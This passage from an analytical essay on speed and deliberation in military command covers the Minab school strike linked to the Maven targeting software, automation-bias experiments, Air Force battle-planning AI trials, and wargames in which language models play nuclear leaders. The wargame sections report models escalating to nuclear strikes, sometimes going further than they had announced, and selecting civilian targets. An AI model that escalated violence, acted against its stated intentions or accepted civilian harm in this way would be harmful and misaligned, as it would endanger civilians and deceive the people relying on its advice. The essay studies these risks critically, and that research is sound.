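In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and called it "human error in wartime". In July, CNN's sources blamed the commanders who bypassed the warnings. In September, Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the unpublished review, gave a longer list of causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists them as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the administration, and CCTV's summary of the September reporting gives the same causes except the staffing cuts.

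Some of Central Command's staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on a target. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

These accounts mostly describe different parts of the same failure, and the old record appears in all of them. But the July and September accounts are in some tension. CNN's sources say commanders ignored a system's warnings, whereas Bloomberg's say staff were counting on a system to warn them. Perhaps the warnings appeared in the older databases while many officers worked mainly in Maven.

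Whether better software could have helped depends on which account is closer to the truth. If commanders saw the warnings and overrode them, it would have changed little. If staff assumed the record was sound because Maven showed no flag, they showed a form of automation bias, and displaying the database's warnings on the Maven screen might have saved the school.

"Human error" is also an incomplete explanation. People skipped the checks while trying to supply more than 1,000 targets for a single day, a pace that Maven's speed helped make possible. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision to strike. He is probably right, but that doesn't mean the person could have discovered the mistake from what was on the screen. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16 made a similar point, saying that human approval may not be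 enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### The unpublished investigation

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Within a week, the military had completed the first two stages of its damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. A third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. A US official told Cohen that an independent investigation was meant to replace it. Other sources said the review and the investigation could have gone ahead together, and that the Pentagon wanted to avoid another embarrassing assessment like the one that had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2025 strikes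 on Iran's nuclear sites.

The independent investigator submitted a report in April, but Central Command kept it for further examination. The senators asked for it by July 20 and didn't get it. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that it would not be released until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had still not released the findings when O'Connor wrote about the war on November 26. The United States hasn't formally accepted responsibility, although Cooper has testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

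This delay also did military harm. Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews with those involved in the strike, so commanders who were still attacking Iran could not learn from them. In Boyd's terms, American forces were acting quickly but observing the results of this strike very slowly. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking a decision afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made it.

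### What slower action would have changed

If Central Command had waited a day and then consulted the same database, it would have found the same naval facility listed. The share of errors that such a check catches, c in the rule for waiting, is zero. Reviewers may already have had as much as 48 hours with this target, and they still missed the error. They needed separate evidence, such as a recent photograph or the analyst's note from 2019.

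The harm from delay, D, would have been tiny, as it is for any fixed building. The Americans didn't need to postpone the whole opening attack, which could have lost them the advantage of surprise. The senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, so staff could have checked the list beforehand. They could also have left one doubtful building off the first day's list and attacked the rest.

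Planners could have checked all 1,000 records without knowing which one was wrong. At 20 minutes each, the review time in the 100-minute example, this would have taken 333 hours, or a working week for eight or nine people.

Staff could also have used the warnings to decide which targets to check. As an invented example, suppose one record in 1,000 is wrong and a check catches 95% of errors. A commander should then be 99.9% sure of a typical target, and the limit on D/F in the rule for waiting is about 0.001. The fixed building had an assumed D/F of 0.01, so a check wouldn't be worth the delay. But if one in 20 of the records that carry a warning is wrong, the commander should be only 95% sure of those targets. The limit then rises to about 0.05, and the commander should check first. Treating the warnings as an obstacle was a mistake because they identified the few targets that were worth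 the time to check.

Delaying the strike, even without any checking, might have saved most of the children, because the school was closing and would probably have been empty by evening. That would have been luck, though, and the same delay could easily have killed more people if the misidentified building had been a block of flats.

A shorter target list for the first day would have been a more reliable remedy, since the same staff would have had more time for each target. But some Iranian weapons would have survived longer, and Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the early days of the war. That is a good reason to hurry when the target is a missile launcher, but a much weaker one when it is an old building beside a naval base.

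### The duty to verify targets

The law of war already requires some of this checking. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, and the senators rely on that duty in their letter.

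"Feasible" generally means practicable given the circumstances and military needs. A planning staff with several weeks can do far more than a ship's captain facing an incoming missile, so commanders who rush unnecessarily have a poor excuse for skipping a check. Faster software should also make the duty more demanding, because a commander can hardly argue that there was no time to compare two satellite images if a program can do it in seconds.

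EconoTimes reports that the UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. An honest mistake normally isn't a war crime, so whether this strike was one depends largely on what commanders knew about the warnings and why they went ahead. The Pentagon's report might help clarify both.

### Central Command's changes

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes the main ones. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff use more public information about civilian activity near targets and have stricter procedures for updating intelligence before commanders authorise a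 strike.

This is probably the right use of the technology, because it uses at least some of the gain from faster evidence to reduce errors. An automatic comparison of images might have detected the coloured walls at Minab without slowing the campaign.

Even with these changes, Maven can't correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative databases, so after someone corrects an assessment on one screen, the next user may still see the old record. If CNN's sources are right, the earlier problem was that commanders ignored warnings, and adding more warnings doesn't solve that. Staff who already expected Maven to detect old data may now trust it even more and assume that somebody has checked any target without a flag. Experiments on automation bias give some reason to worry about this.

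Members of Congress have proposed their own safeguards, which Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) examines. Outside critics want a rule requiring a pause after grave civilian harm.

It isn't clear whether AI has made American strikes more or less accurate. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour or judgement. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven's AI targeting reduced harm or improved accuracy. A rise in deaths doesn't show that accuracy fell, because a force that strikes far more targets could kill more civilians even with a lower error rate. To settle this, the Pentagon would have to publish the share of strikes that hit the wrong target before and after it introduced Maven.

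### The targets and the political results

The campaign went well at first, judged by its immediate military aims. Attacks in the first 24 hours killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By March 10, Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% and ballistic missile attacks by 90% since the start of the war, according to General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The White House said the campaign hit more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defence targets in its first 38 days. Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, told Task & Purpose (2026) that he favours using AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people.

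The drop in Iranian attacks is the best evidence from this war that speed helped. If faster targeting destroyed launchers before they could fire, it saved lives at American bases and in neighbouring countries. But Caine's figures don't show how much of the drop came from AI, how much from the scale of the bombing, and how much from Iran holding weapons back.

Nine months later, the political results look much worse. Khamenei's son now leads Iran, which still attacks American forces in the region. The Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil is shipped, is effectively blockaded. Trump and Vice President JD Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to Republicans' midterm losses. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He thought they focused too much on the number of targets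 struck and too little on what the strikes were meant to achieve.

*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes a British practice in which a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully carry out a strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or anger a country whose help is needed for a settlement. Software that finds targets faster gives the policy adviser more of these judgements to make in the same time.

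Blaming Maven for the stalemate would be unfair. American forces could have hit the same 13,000 targets over six months and been no closer to a settlement, since Iran's government would have had the same reasons to keep fighting and more time to hide its weapons. The war does count against the fourth premise of the argument for speed, that battlefield gains last. Iran's missile fire fell by 90 percent within eleven days, but by late November the United States still had no settlement.

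## Experiments with people and AI models under time pressure

Experimenters can give many people the same task and vary how much time they have, what advice they get or when they see it. They can also have AI models play the leaders in an invented crisis. These experiments allow comparisons that a real war doesn't, since nobody can rerun the first day of the Iran war with a slower staff or a different screen. But the tasks are far simpler than planning an air campaign, so the results are better at showing how a particular mistake arises than at predicting how often a real headquarters will make it.

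### Cadets, civilians and aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested automation bias in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit, then had 10 or 7 seconds for each of ten more, whose pictures were partly hidden. After each answer, most participants received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly made the advice right or wrong. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

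The table covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer for themselves.

| | Public | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer (share of all these rounds) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer (share of rounds with wrong advice, adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice (share of all these rounds) | 45.1% | 44.4% |

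The adjusted figures allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. On either measure, the cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public did. The cadets also switched more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5% of the time) than when it wasn't (4.6%), while the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases.

The last row is doubtful evidence of algorithm aversion (undue distrust of a machine that is right), although Kahn and colleagues interpret it that way. Only about half of these rounds had correct advice, so the trial counts imply that people "rejected" the correct advice roughly 85% of the time. Many of them had probably already identified the aircraft correctly and had no reason to switch.

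Military training may not explain the cadets' better result. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had given everybody some practice at catching a machine's mistakes. The public's practice scores were also little better than chance, so many civilians had good reason to doubt their own answers, and the statistical adjustment may not fully correct for that difference. The cadets are also students who have never commanded a staff in a war.

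The study also covers only errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice. Participants in the aircraft task could not make errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Some staff at Central Command reportedly made this second kind of error when they assumed a target record was sound because Maven had not flagged it.

Still, the result fits a wider pattern. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't used experts doing tasks from their own field, while five of the nine that did used online workers who had no stake in the answer. People seem to check a machine more carefully when they know the subject and care about the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes an experiment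 in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work. A tired targeting officer has the expertise but may not have the time or energy for that work.

### Hurry and reliance on advice

People rely on AI slightly more when they are short of time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment with 28 participants, measured how far people moved towards the software's answer, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). The average rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it.

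AI advice can help or harm people under time pressure, depending on whether it is accurate. Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports three experiments on reasoning with more than 1,300 people, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). Accurate AI made up for some of the accuracy people lost by hurrying. Faulty AI lowered their accuracy whether or not they were in a hurry. Using the AI also made people more confident, even when it had led them into a mistake.

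This supports part of the argument for speed, since a hurried officer does better with a good tool than without it. But the officer's confidence does not indicate whether the tool is good.

Extra time doesn't necessarily help people resist bad advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more to lose took longer to answer but tended to defer to incorrect AI more often. This difference was only a trend and may not replicate. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, cites another experiment in which people with more time were more likely to drop their first answer and accept the machine's. Sequential testing would predict roughly this if they spent the time looking at the recommendation instead of at new evidence.

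### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing functions are rules that make people stop and think before they accept a conclusion. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to take a "diagnostic time-out" or name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Designers of AI tools have borrowed the idea, and their software may hold back its advice for a while, show it only on request, or make the user commit to an answer first.

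*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in early studies of simple one-off decisions, forcing rules reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations of the machine's advice, which can even make people accept wrong answers. But it also mentions a recent study in which three forcing rules did not reduce bias among 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The rules worked least well for people who don't enjoy thinking hard, who are probably the people a commander would most want them to help.

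*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time, though participants didn't know the figure. In one experiment, people saw the AI's answer at once in some blocks of trials and had to ask for it in others. Another used the same design with a percentage showing how similar the faces were. In the last, people gave their own answer first and saw the AI's only if it disagreed.

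None of these arrangements made people significantly more accurate overall. People followed the AI's plain answer more when they asked for it than when it appeared automatically, perhaps because they asked when they were unsure. When they had already committed to an answer of their own, they followed the AI less and rejected its mistakes more confidently, but they also rejected more of its correct advice.

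The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is for a commit-first rule to reduce total mistakes, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly reject. In 1,000 decisions, this AI would be right 925 times and wrong 75 times. If the rule helps people catch another 12% of the AI's errors, it prevents nine mistakes. If it also leads them to reject just 1% more of the correct answers, it causes about nine, which cancels the gain.

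That sum counts all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 buildings as targets, of which 75 are false, and striking a false target does ten times as much harm as sparing a genuine one. Rejecting 1% more of the genuine targets would then be worthwhile if people also rejected a little over 1% more of the false ones. So a rule that doesn't improve overall accuracy could still make a bombing campaign less harmful.

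The case for having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation is weaker in missile defence. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes an experiment in which, under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation before deciding were faster than people who saw it afterwards, and about as accurate. People also dislike being slowed down. In earlier work, the rules that reduced overreliance most were often the ones users found frustrating, and a frustrated crew may stop following a rule once nobody is watching.

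The cadets in the aircraft test also identified the aircraft themselves before hearing from the adviser. But Maven's users see a yellow box around a possible target before they have formed their own view. The cadets could therefore have shown a lower rate of automation bias than they would at a Maven screen.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) in Las Vegas. In each, teams of programmers had about two weeks to build AI tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The Air Force then compared what people produced with and without the tools.

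| Round | Task | Time | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH 1, April | Work out what actions are possible against a target or other object | Seven times faster with the tools | Three times as many valid options; machine errors "on par" with human ones |
| DASH 2, July | Match weapons to targets | Under 10 seconds, against about 16 minutes for people | Officially "on par" with people; a general said not all plans were viable |
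| DASH 3, September | Plan a sequence of actions | Under 1 minute, against about 19 for people | Best tools 97% viable; people 48% |

The official accounts are favorable. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, quotes a colonel who called the first round's error rate "not bad for a week's worth of coding". After the second round, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that tools from two companies had each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

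Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the programme behind the tests, was more cautious about that round. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he told reporters that the software wrote ten plans in roughly eight seconds while people took 16 minutes to write three, but that its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

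The general's account and the official one can both be true if people's plans were often unworkable too. Only 48% of the human plans passed in the third round, which suggests that they were. According to the official account, one algorithm's recommendations in the second round were 70% valid and would have been more than 90% valid after a single adjustment.

By the third round, the best software seems to have beaten people on quality as well as speed. This result, reported by Henley (2026) in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, compares the best of several tools with typical human performance, which somewhat favours the software. A larger problem is that the simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers introduced events such as airfield closures by hand. Weather was the general's example of what the software had got wrong two months earlier, so we can't tell from the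 97% figure whether the programmers had fixed that fault.

Practice may also explain some of the improvement in the first round, because the battle managers worked through a scenario without the tools before doing a similar one with them.

Even with these reservations, the software saves enough time that a commander could use some of it for checking. If the software writes a plan in one minute and an experienced officer examines it for ten, the plan is still ready eight minutes sooner than a human staff's. But even at ten seconds per option, one officer would need almost 17 hours to look through the 6,000 options the software produces in an hour, so the software would have to discard most of them first, as in Talbert's triage trap.

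In these tests, a "viable" plan is one that could work, whether or not anyone should carry it out. A plan to bomb a rival's missile trucks might have enough fuel, the right weapons and a sensible route, but still start a nuclear war.

### A nuclear crisis played by three models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since superseded. The models played 18 games against each other and three against copies of themselves.

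On each turn, a model had to assess the situation and predict what its opponent would do. It then announced an intention and chose an action, but the action didn't have to match the intention. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could wait to see the other's move.

The models chose from 30 actions based on the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. They saw the actions' descriptions but not their numerical values, which Payne used for scoring.

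| Value | Action |
| --- | --- |
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return all forces to their starting positions |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven non-nuclear steps, from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 175 | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward |
| 250 and 350 | Demonstrate a nuclear weapon; threaten the opponent's forces |
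| 450 | Make a limited nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 and 725 | Strike a base in the opponent's homeland; make several tactical nuclear strikes |
| 850 and 950 | Threaten major cities; give a final warning |
| 1000 | Attack the capital and population centres with nuclear weapons |

The numbers rank the actions, but the distances between them have no natural meaning, so a score of 900 isn't nine times as violent as 100. Even the order is open to argument, because a threat to destroy cities (850) ranks above several actual nuclear strikes (725). Payne reports that 95% of games crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use, counting every action at 450 or above. The share of games with actual nuclear use may be somewhat lower, since a model could reach 850 by threatening to strike without having fired anything.

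Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, and whoever held more territory when time ran out won. The models' records against their rivals were very different in the two groups:

| Model | Open-ended wins | Deadline wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

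GPT-5.2 changed most between open-ended games and games with a deadline. Its win rate rose from 0% to 75%, and the median of the highest level it reached in each game rose from 175 to 900. It typically went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward in open-ended games, but reached threats against cities when there was a deadline.

In one game, GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained for 18 turns, and its opponent, Gemini, predicted conventional war on the next turn. Instead, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes. In another game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

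### The accident rule

Three games reached 1000, full strategic nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a rule that Payne had written to imitate accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at 125 or above, the program had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side whose action was replaced knew that the escalation was accidental.

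GPT-5.2 chose 950 in one of these games and 725 in the other. It described the 725 choice as "controlled" and limited to military targets. The accident then raised that choice by three steps, the most the rule allows, and turned it into an attack on cities.

GPT-5.2 therefore did not choose all-out nuclear war, but it escalated far enough that one accident could cause it. The same accident could move a model that stays at 125 to 350, which is a threat. At a 10% chance per turn, a side that spends ten turns at nuclear levels has about a 65% chance of at least one accident, so it is a poor plan to rely on stopping just short of the worst outcome. Scharre feared this kind of inadvertent escalation, but here it resulted from leaders leaving themselves no room for error and did not require fast machines.

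### Deadlines and the price of restraint

Deadlines may have made GPT-5.2 aggressive, though the sample is small. The model won six of its 12 games against rivals, all in the eight games with deadlines. If deadlines made no difference, the chance of all six wins falling in those eight games would be about 3%.

But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the open-ended games, which were about keeping allies or about a rising power challenging a declining one. The instructions for one deadline scenario said that the opponent was preparing a nuclear attack, that the side striking first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". The instructions for another said that defeat would destroy the country's political system and that all options must be considered. Both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars happened in these two scenarios. A model that escalates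 in these games may be responding to the threat or the deadline, or simply following the instructions.

Payne acknowledges the problem, but thinks each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the deadline the more likely cause. A third scenario, about mining rights, gives him some support. It involved no existential threat and no hint that nuclear weapons were needed, yet GPT-5.2 peaked between 450 and 725. But the players were also told that the loser would get nothing. A cleaner test would be to run the mining game without a deadline and the alliance game with one.

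The deadlines left the models as much opportunity to reason on the last turn as on the first. But a side that was behind on the last turn could no longer wait, because it would have no later turn in which to recover. The games therefore resemble the situation of a leader facing an ultimatum more than that of an officer with seven seconds to identify an aircraft. They are closer to July 1914, when some generals thought their position was getting worse every day, and to the first-strike threshold, where expecting to lose by waiting makes attack look better.

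The open-ended games are evidence against simply preferring restraint. GPT-5.2 lost all four. It repeatedly predicted milder behavior from its rivals than they showed, and they adapted to the low risk of pushing it. Claude did well by doing what it announced at low levels of escalation, which built trust, and then often going further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved. A real government that shows it will never respond forcefully may be pushed in the same way, as Jervis's deterrence model would predict for a greedy opponent.

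The rules exaggerate the lesson, though. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory from the other, in proportion to the gap between their actions, and deaths did not affect the result. A country would be recorded as the winner if it gained a province after a nuclear exchange, and as the loser if it gave up the province but kept its cities. The 75% therefore measures success in the contest, which is closer to tactical effectiveness than to security.

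Restraint worked much better when both sides practised it. In the alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without either going beyond 125, although one slowly lost territory. In a different scenario, a game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. The two copies were equally credible. Each treated the other's threats as credible and escalated in response.

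No model in any game chose one of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Kennedy's secret promise to remove the missiles from Turkey was the kind of concession the models never made. If a government asked such a model for options in a crisis, the options it left out might matter more than how it ranked the rest.

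### Changing the instructions

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that five models tended to escalate in a simpler game, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested whether an ordinary user could reduce the escalation. They adapted Rivera's game, in which one model plays eight countries for 14 simulated days, and chose a small model with little safety training because they expected it to be hard to restrain. Each action had a score, from −2, for steps such as peace talks, to 60, for nuclear attack. They ran each version ten times.

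| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.37 | |
| Added a short summary of research on escalation | | 8% |
| Asked the model to write about balancing its aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asked the model to write about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |
| Halved the randomness setting | 3.96 | 38% |
| Cut the randomness setting almost to zero | 3.33 | 48% |

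The two writing tasks come closest to making a model deliberate before it acts. The content of the deliberation seems to have mattered more than the pause, because Payne's models also had to write an assessment and a forecast every turn, and they still escalated. Telling a model what scholars know about escalation had very little effect. When it was told to look for a way out, nuclear attacks disappeared from the ten runs, although the countries still grew more hostile over the 14 days.

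Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature, but their experiment supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. They didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, and every country in a game received the same instruction to de-escalate, so there was no opponent without it to exploit the others' restraint. If only one side had been told to de-escalate, it might have fared like GPT-5.2 in Payne's open-ended games.

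Since a few dozen words can make a model less aggressive, a few dozen others can presumably make it more aggressive just as easily. An officer who asks for "decisive options" might get a different war plan from one who asks for "ways to end this", without realising how much the wording affected the answer.

The choice of AI model also matters. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 all selected some civilian targets across 90 simulated conflicts. LLaMA-3.1 did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini-2.5 0.90 times. Across the models, a measure of how much civilian harm they accepted rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. This rise is another reason to doubt that more time does much good while both sides keep fighting.

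### Simulated leaders and real ones

A model playing a president has no ministers who disagree with it, no allies to consult and no family in the target area. Over five or six days in 1962, Kennedy's advisers changed their minds partly because they argued with one another and partly because new photographs arrived. The models in Payne's game had no such arguments and received no new photographs. Payne suspects that they use nuclear weapons readily because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. But he allows that people may be less restrained than the record suggests, since no crisis between nuclear powers has pushed them that far.

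The models may also have been reproducing their training data. Payne based the two leaders loosely on Kennedy and Khrushchev, and language models are trained on a great deal of writing about Cold War strategy. He answers that the three models played very differently with the same instructions, and that each kept its own style when it changed sides. This makes simple imitation less likely, but it doesn't show that the models are good stand-ins for people, since each could have imitated a different part of the literature.

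Simulations are more useful as tests of the software itself. They can show that GPT-5.2's advice changes sharply between one description of a crisis and another, whether or not the model thinks like a president. The tests need to use the version a headquarters will run, with its own instructions and data, because a military contractor may have altered the model substantially.

In practice an officer would probably read the model's advice and then decide. The cadets rejected most of the bad advice they received, but they could check it against a picture of the aircraft and a list of features. A model's recommendation to threaten a rival's cities is harder to verify. Before relying on a model, a staff could describe the same crisis to it twice, once with an hour left to decide and once with a week, and see whether its recommendation changes.

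## Ways to build delay into command

A government that wants time to think in a crisis has to arrange it beforehand, because it can't build submarines or train analysts once missiles are in the air. It can create that time through its forces, procedures, software and agreements with rivals. Each measure in the table slows a particular decision but also gives an opponent something to exploit.

| Measure | Decision it slows | Main cost | How an opponent could exploit it | Could outsiders verify it? |
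| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survivable weapons | Nuclear retaliation | Very expensive | Cut their communications | Partly, by counting submarines in port |
| Lower alert levels | Any nuclear launch | Hours or days to get ready again | Re-arm first | Bombers yes, silos only with inspectors |
| Expiry dates on target data | Strikes on fixed sites | Analysts' time | Move in just after a check | No |
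| Minimum review time | Strikes that software recommends | Some lost targets | Act within the wait | No |
| Second approval | Sensitive strikes, nuclear launch | Second person may be unreachable | Kill or isolate that person | The rule yes, the practice no |
| Pause after civilian harm | Similar strikes afterwards | Fewer attacks for a time | Fake evidence of harm | Yes, if the findings are public |
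| Rate limits | Strike approvals, automated fire | Targets left waiting | Flood the system with decoys | Hardly |
| Automatic halts | Automated fire | False halts | Send strange data before attacking | Hardly |
| Direct links | Replies to unclear incidents | Small | Stall or lie | Yes, both ends can test the line |

### Forces that can afford to wait

A government can wait out a doubtful warning if enough of its weapons would survive an attack. Suppose a country has 100 missiles in silos and two submarines at sea with 16 missiles each, and a surprise attack would destroy 90 of the missiles in silos. The government could fire all 132 missiles if it launched on warning, and would still have 42 if it waited and the attack was real. If 40 are enough to deter its rival, launching early gains it little. Without the submarines, it would have only 10 left after an attack, and it would be under heavy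 pressure to treat the warning as real.

If nuclear-armed submarines can't retaliate without an order, an opponent may do better to attack headquarters and radio links than to hunt for the submarines. In Britain, each new prime minister writes a sealed letter of instructions to the submarine commanders, who open it only if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the government. An enemy therefore can't count on preventing retaliation by striking London first, so the prime minister has less reason to hurry.

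A government can also make its weapons physically slower to fire. American bomber crews used to wait on alert near loaded aircraft, including during the false alarms of June 1980. President George H. W. Bush ended that alert in 1991. China long kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles. Putting them together takes hours or days, which would normally be enough time to discover a false alarm.

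Storing warheads apart from missiles could lead to a race to re-arm. If both rivals do it, and one needs 6 hours to refit its warheads while the other needs 24, the faster side has 18 hours in which only its missiles are armed. In a crisis, either government may start refitting early as a precaution and alarm the other. Keeping the submarines ready removes most of the faster side's advantage, because a first strike would still bring retaliation.

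A promise to remove warheads from missiles is more credible than a promise to change the missiles' targets, because inspectors can confirm the removal and it takes a long time to undo. In 1994 the United States and Russia announced that they would stop aiming missiles at each other, but neither could check that the other had done so, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. Satellites can show that bombers are parked without weapons, but not how a missile in a silo is targeted.

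### Expiry dates and second opinions

At Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed notices that their intelligence was out of date. An expiry date would be harder to ignore. Each target record would show when someone last confirmed it with new evidence. Once a year had passed since then, for example, the software would keep the target off strike lists until an analyst had checked it again. A senior officer could override the block, but would have to sign for each target and give a reason.

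This work requires few staff if they do it in peacetime. At 20 minutes each, checking 10,000 buildings once a year takes about 3,300 hours, which is full-time work for two analysts. Checking them every three months takes eight analysts. Recent photographs may be scarcer than analysts, though. An opponent who learned the schedule could also move a headquarters into a building just after its check, so staff need to check important targets again shortly before a strike.

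A second approval helps only if the second person can catch mistakes the first missed. Suppose a list contains 100 false targets and one reviewer misses 10 of them. A second reviewer who also misses one in ten, independently, would leave 1. But if 8 of those 10 are undetectable from the file because the file is wrong, a second reviewer who reads the same file will also miss all 8. It would be better to give the second reviewer new photographs and withhold the software's recommendation.

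American missile crews work in pairs, but the president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. Requiring a second official to agree would slow a rash first strike. But an enemy could then block a response by killing that official or cutting off their communications, so the law would have to name deputies and perhaps drop the requirement after a confirmed nuclear explosion.

### A five-second floor

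Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, wants Congress to set a minimum review time. In ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's lethal recommendation and the resulting attack. The rule would cover attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when time is not critical. Systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells would be exempt, and commanders could waive the rule when they needed to.

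Viteznik takes the number mainly from studies of drivers taking back control of an automated car. With less than about three seconds, drivers can't build even a minimal picture of the situation. Their understanding improves with more time, but the gains shrink after about seven seconds. For an upper limit, Viteznik cites research in which soldiers became noticeably worse at telling friend from foe when position updates arrived about ten seconds late.

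Neither comparison fits very well. A driver has to notice a lorry, which is easier than working out whether the people in it are soldiers. The combat research measured the harm from old information, and an officer who spends ten seconds looking at current information doesn't suffer that harm. Viteznik also cites the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. The operator had less than ten seconds, but Viteznik admits that this doesn't prove a five-second floor would have saved the aircraft.

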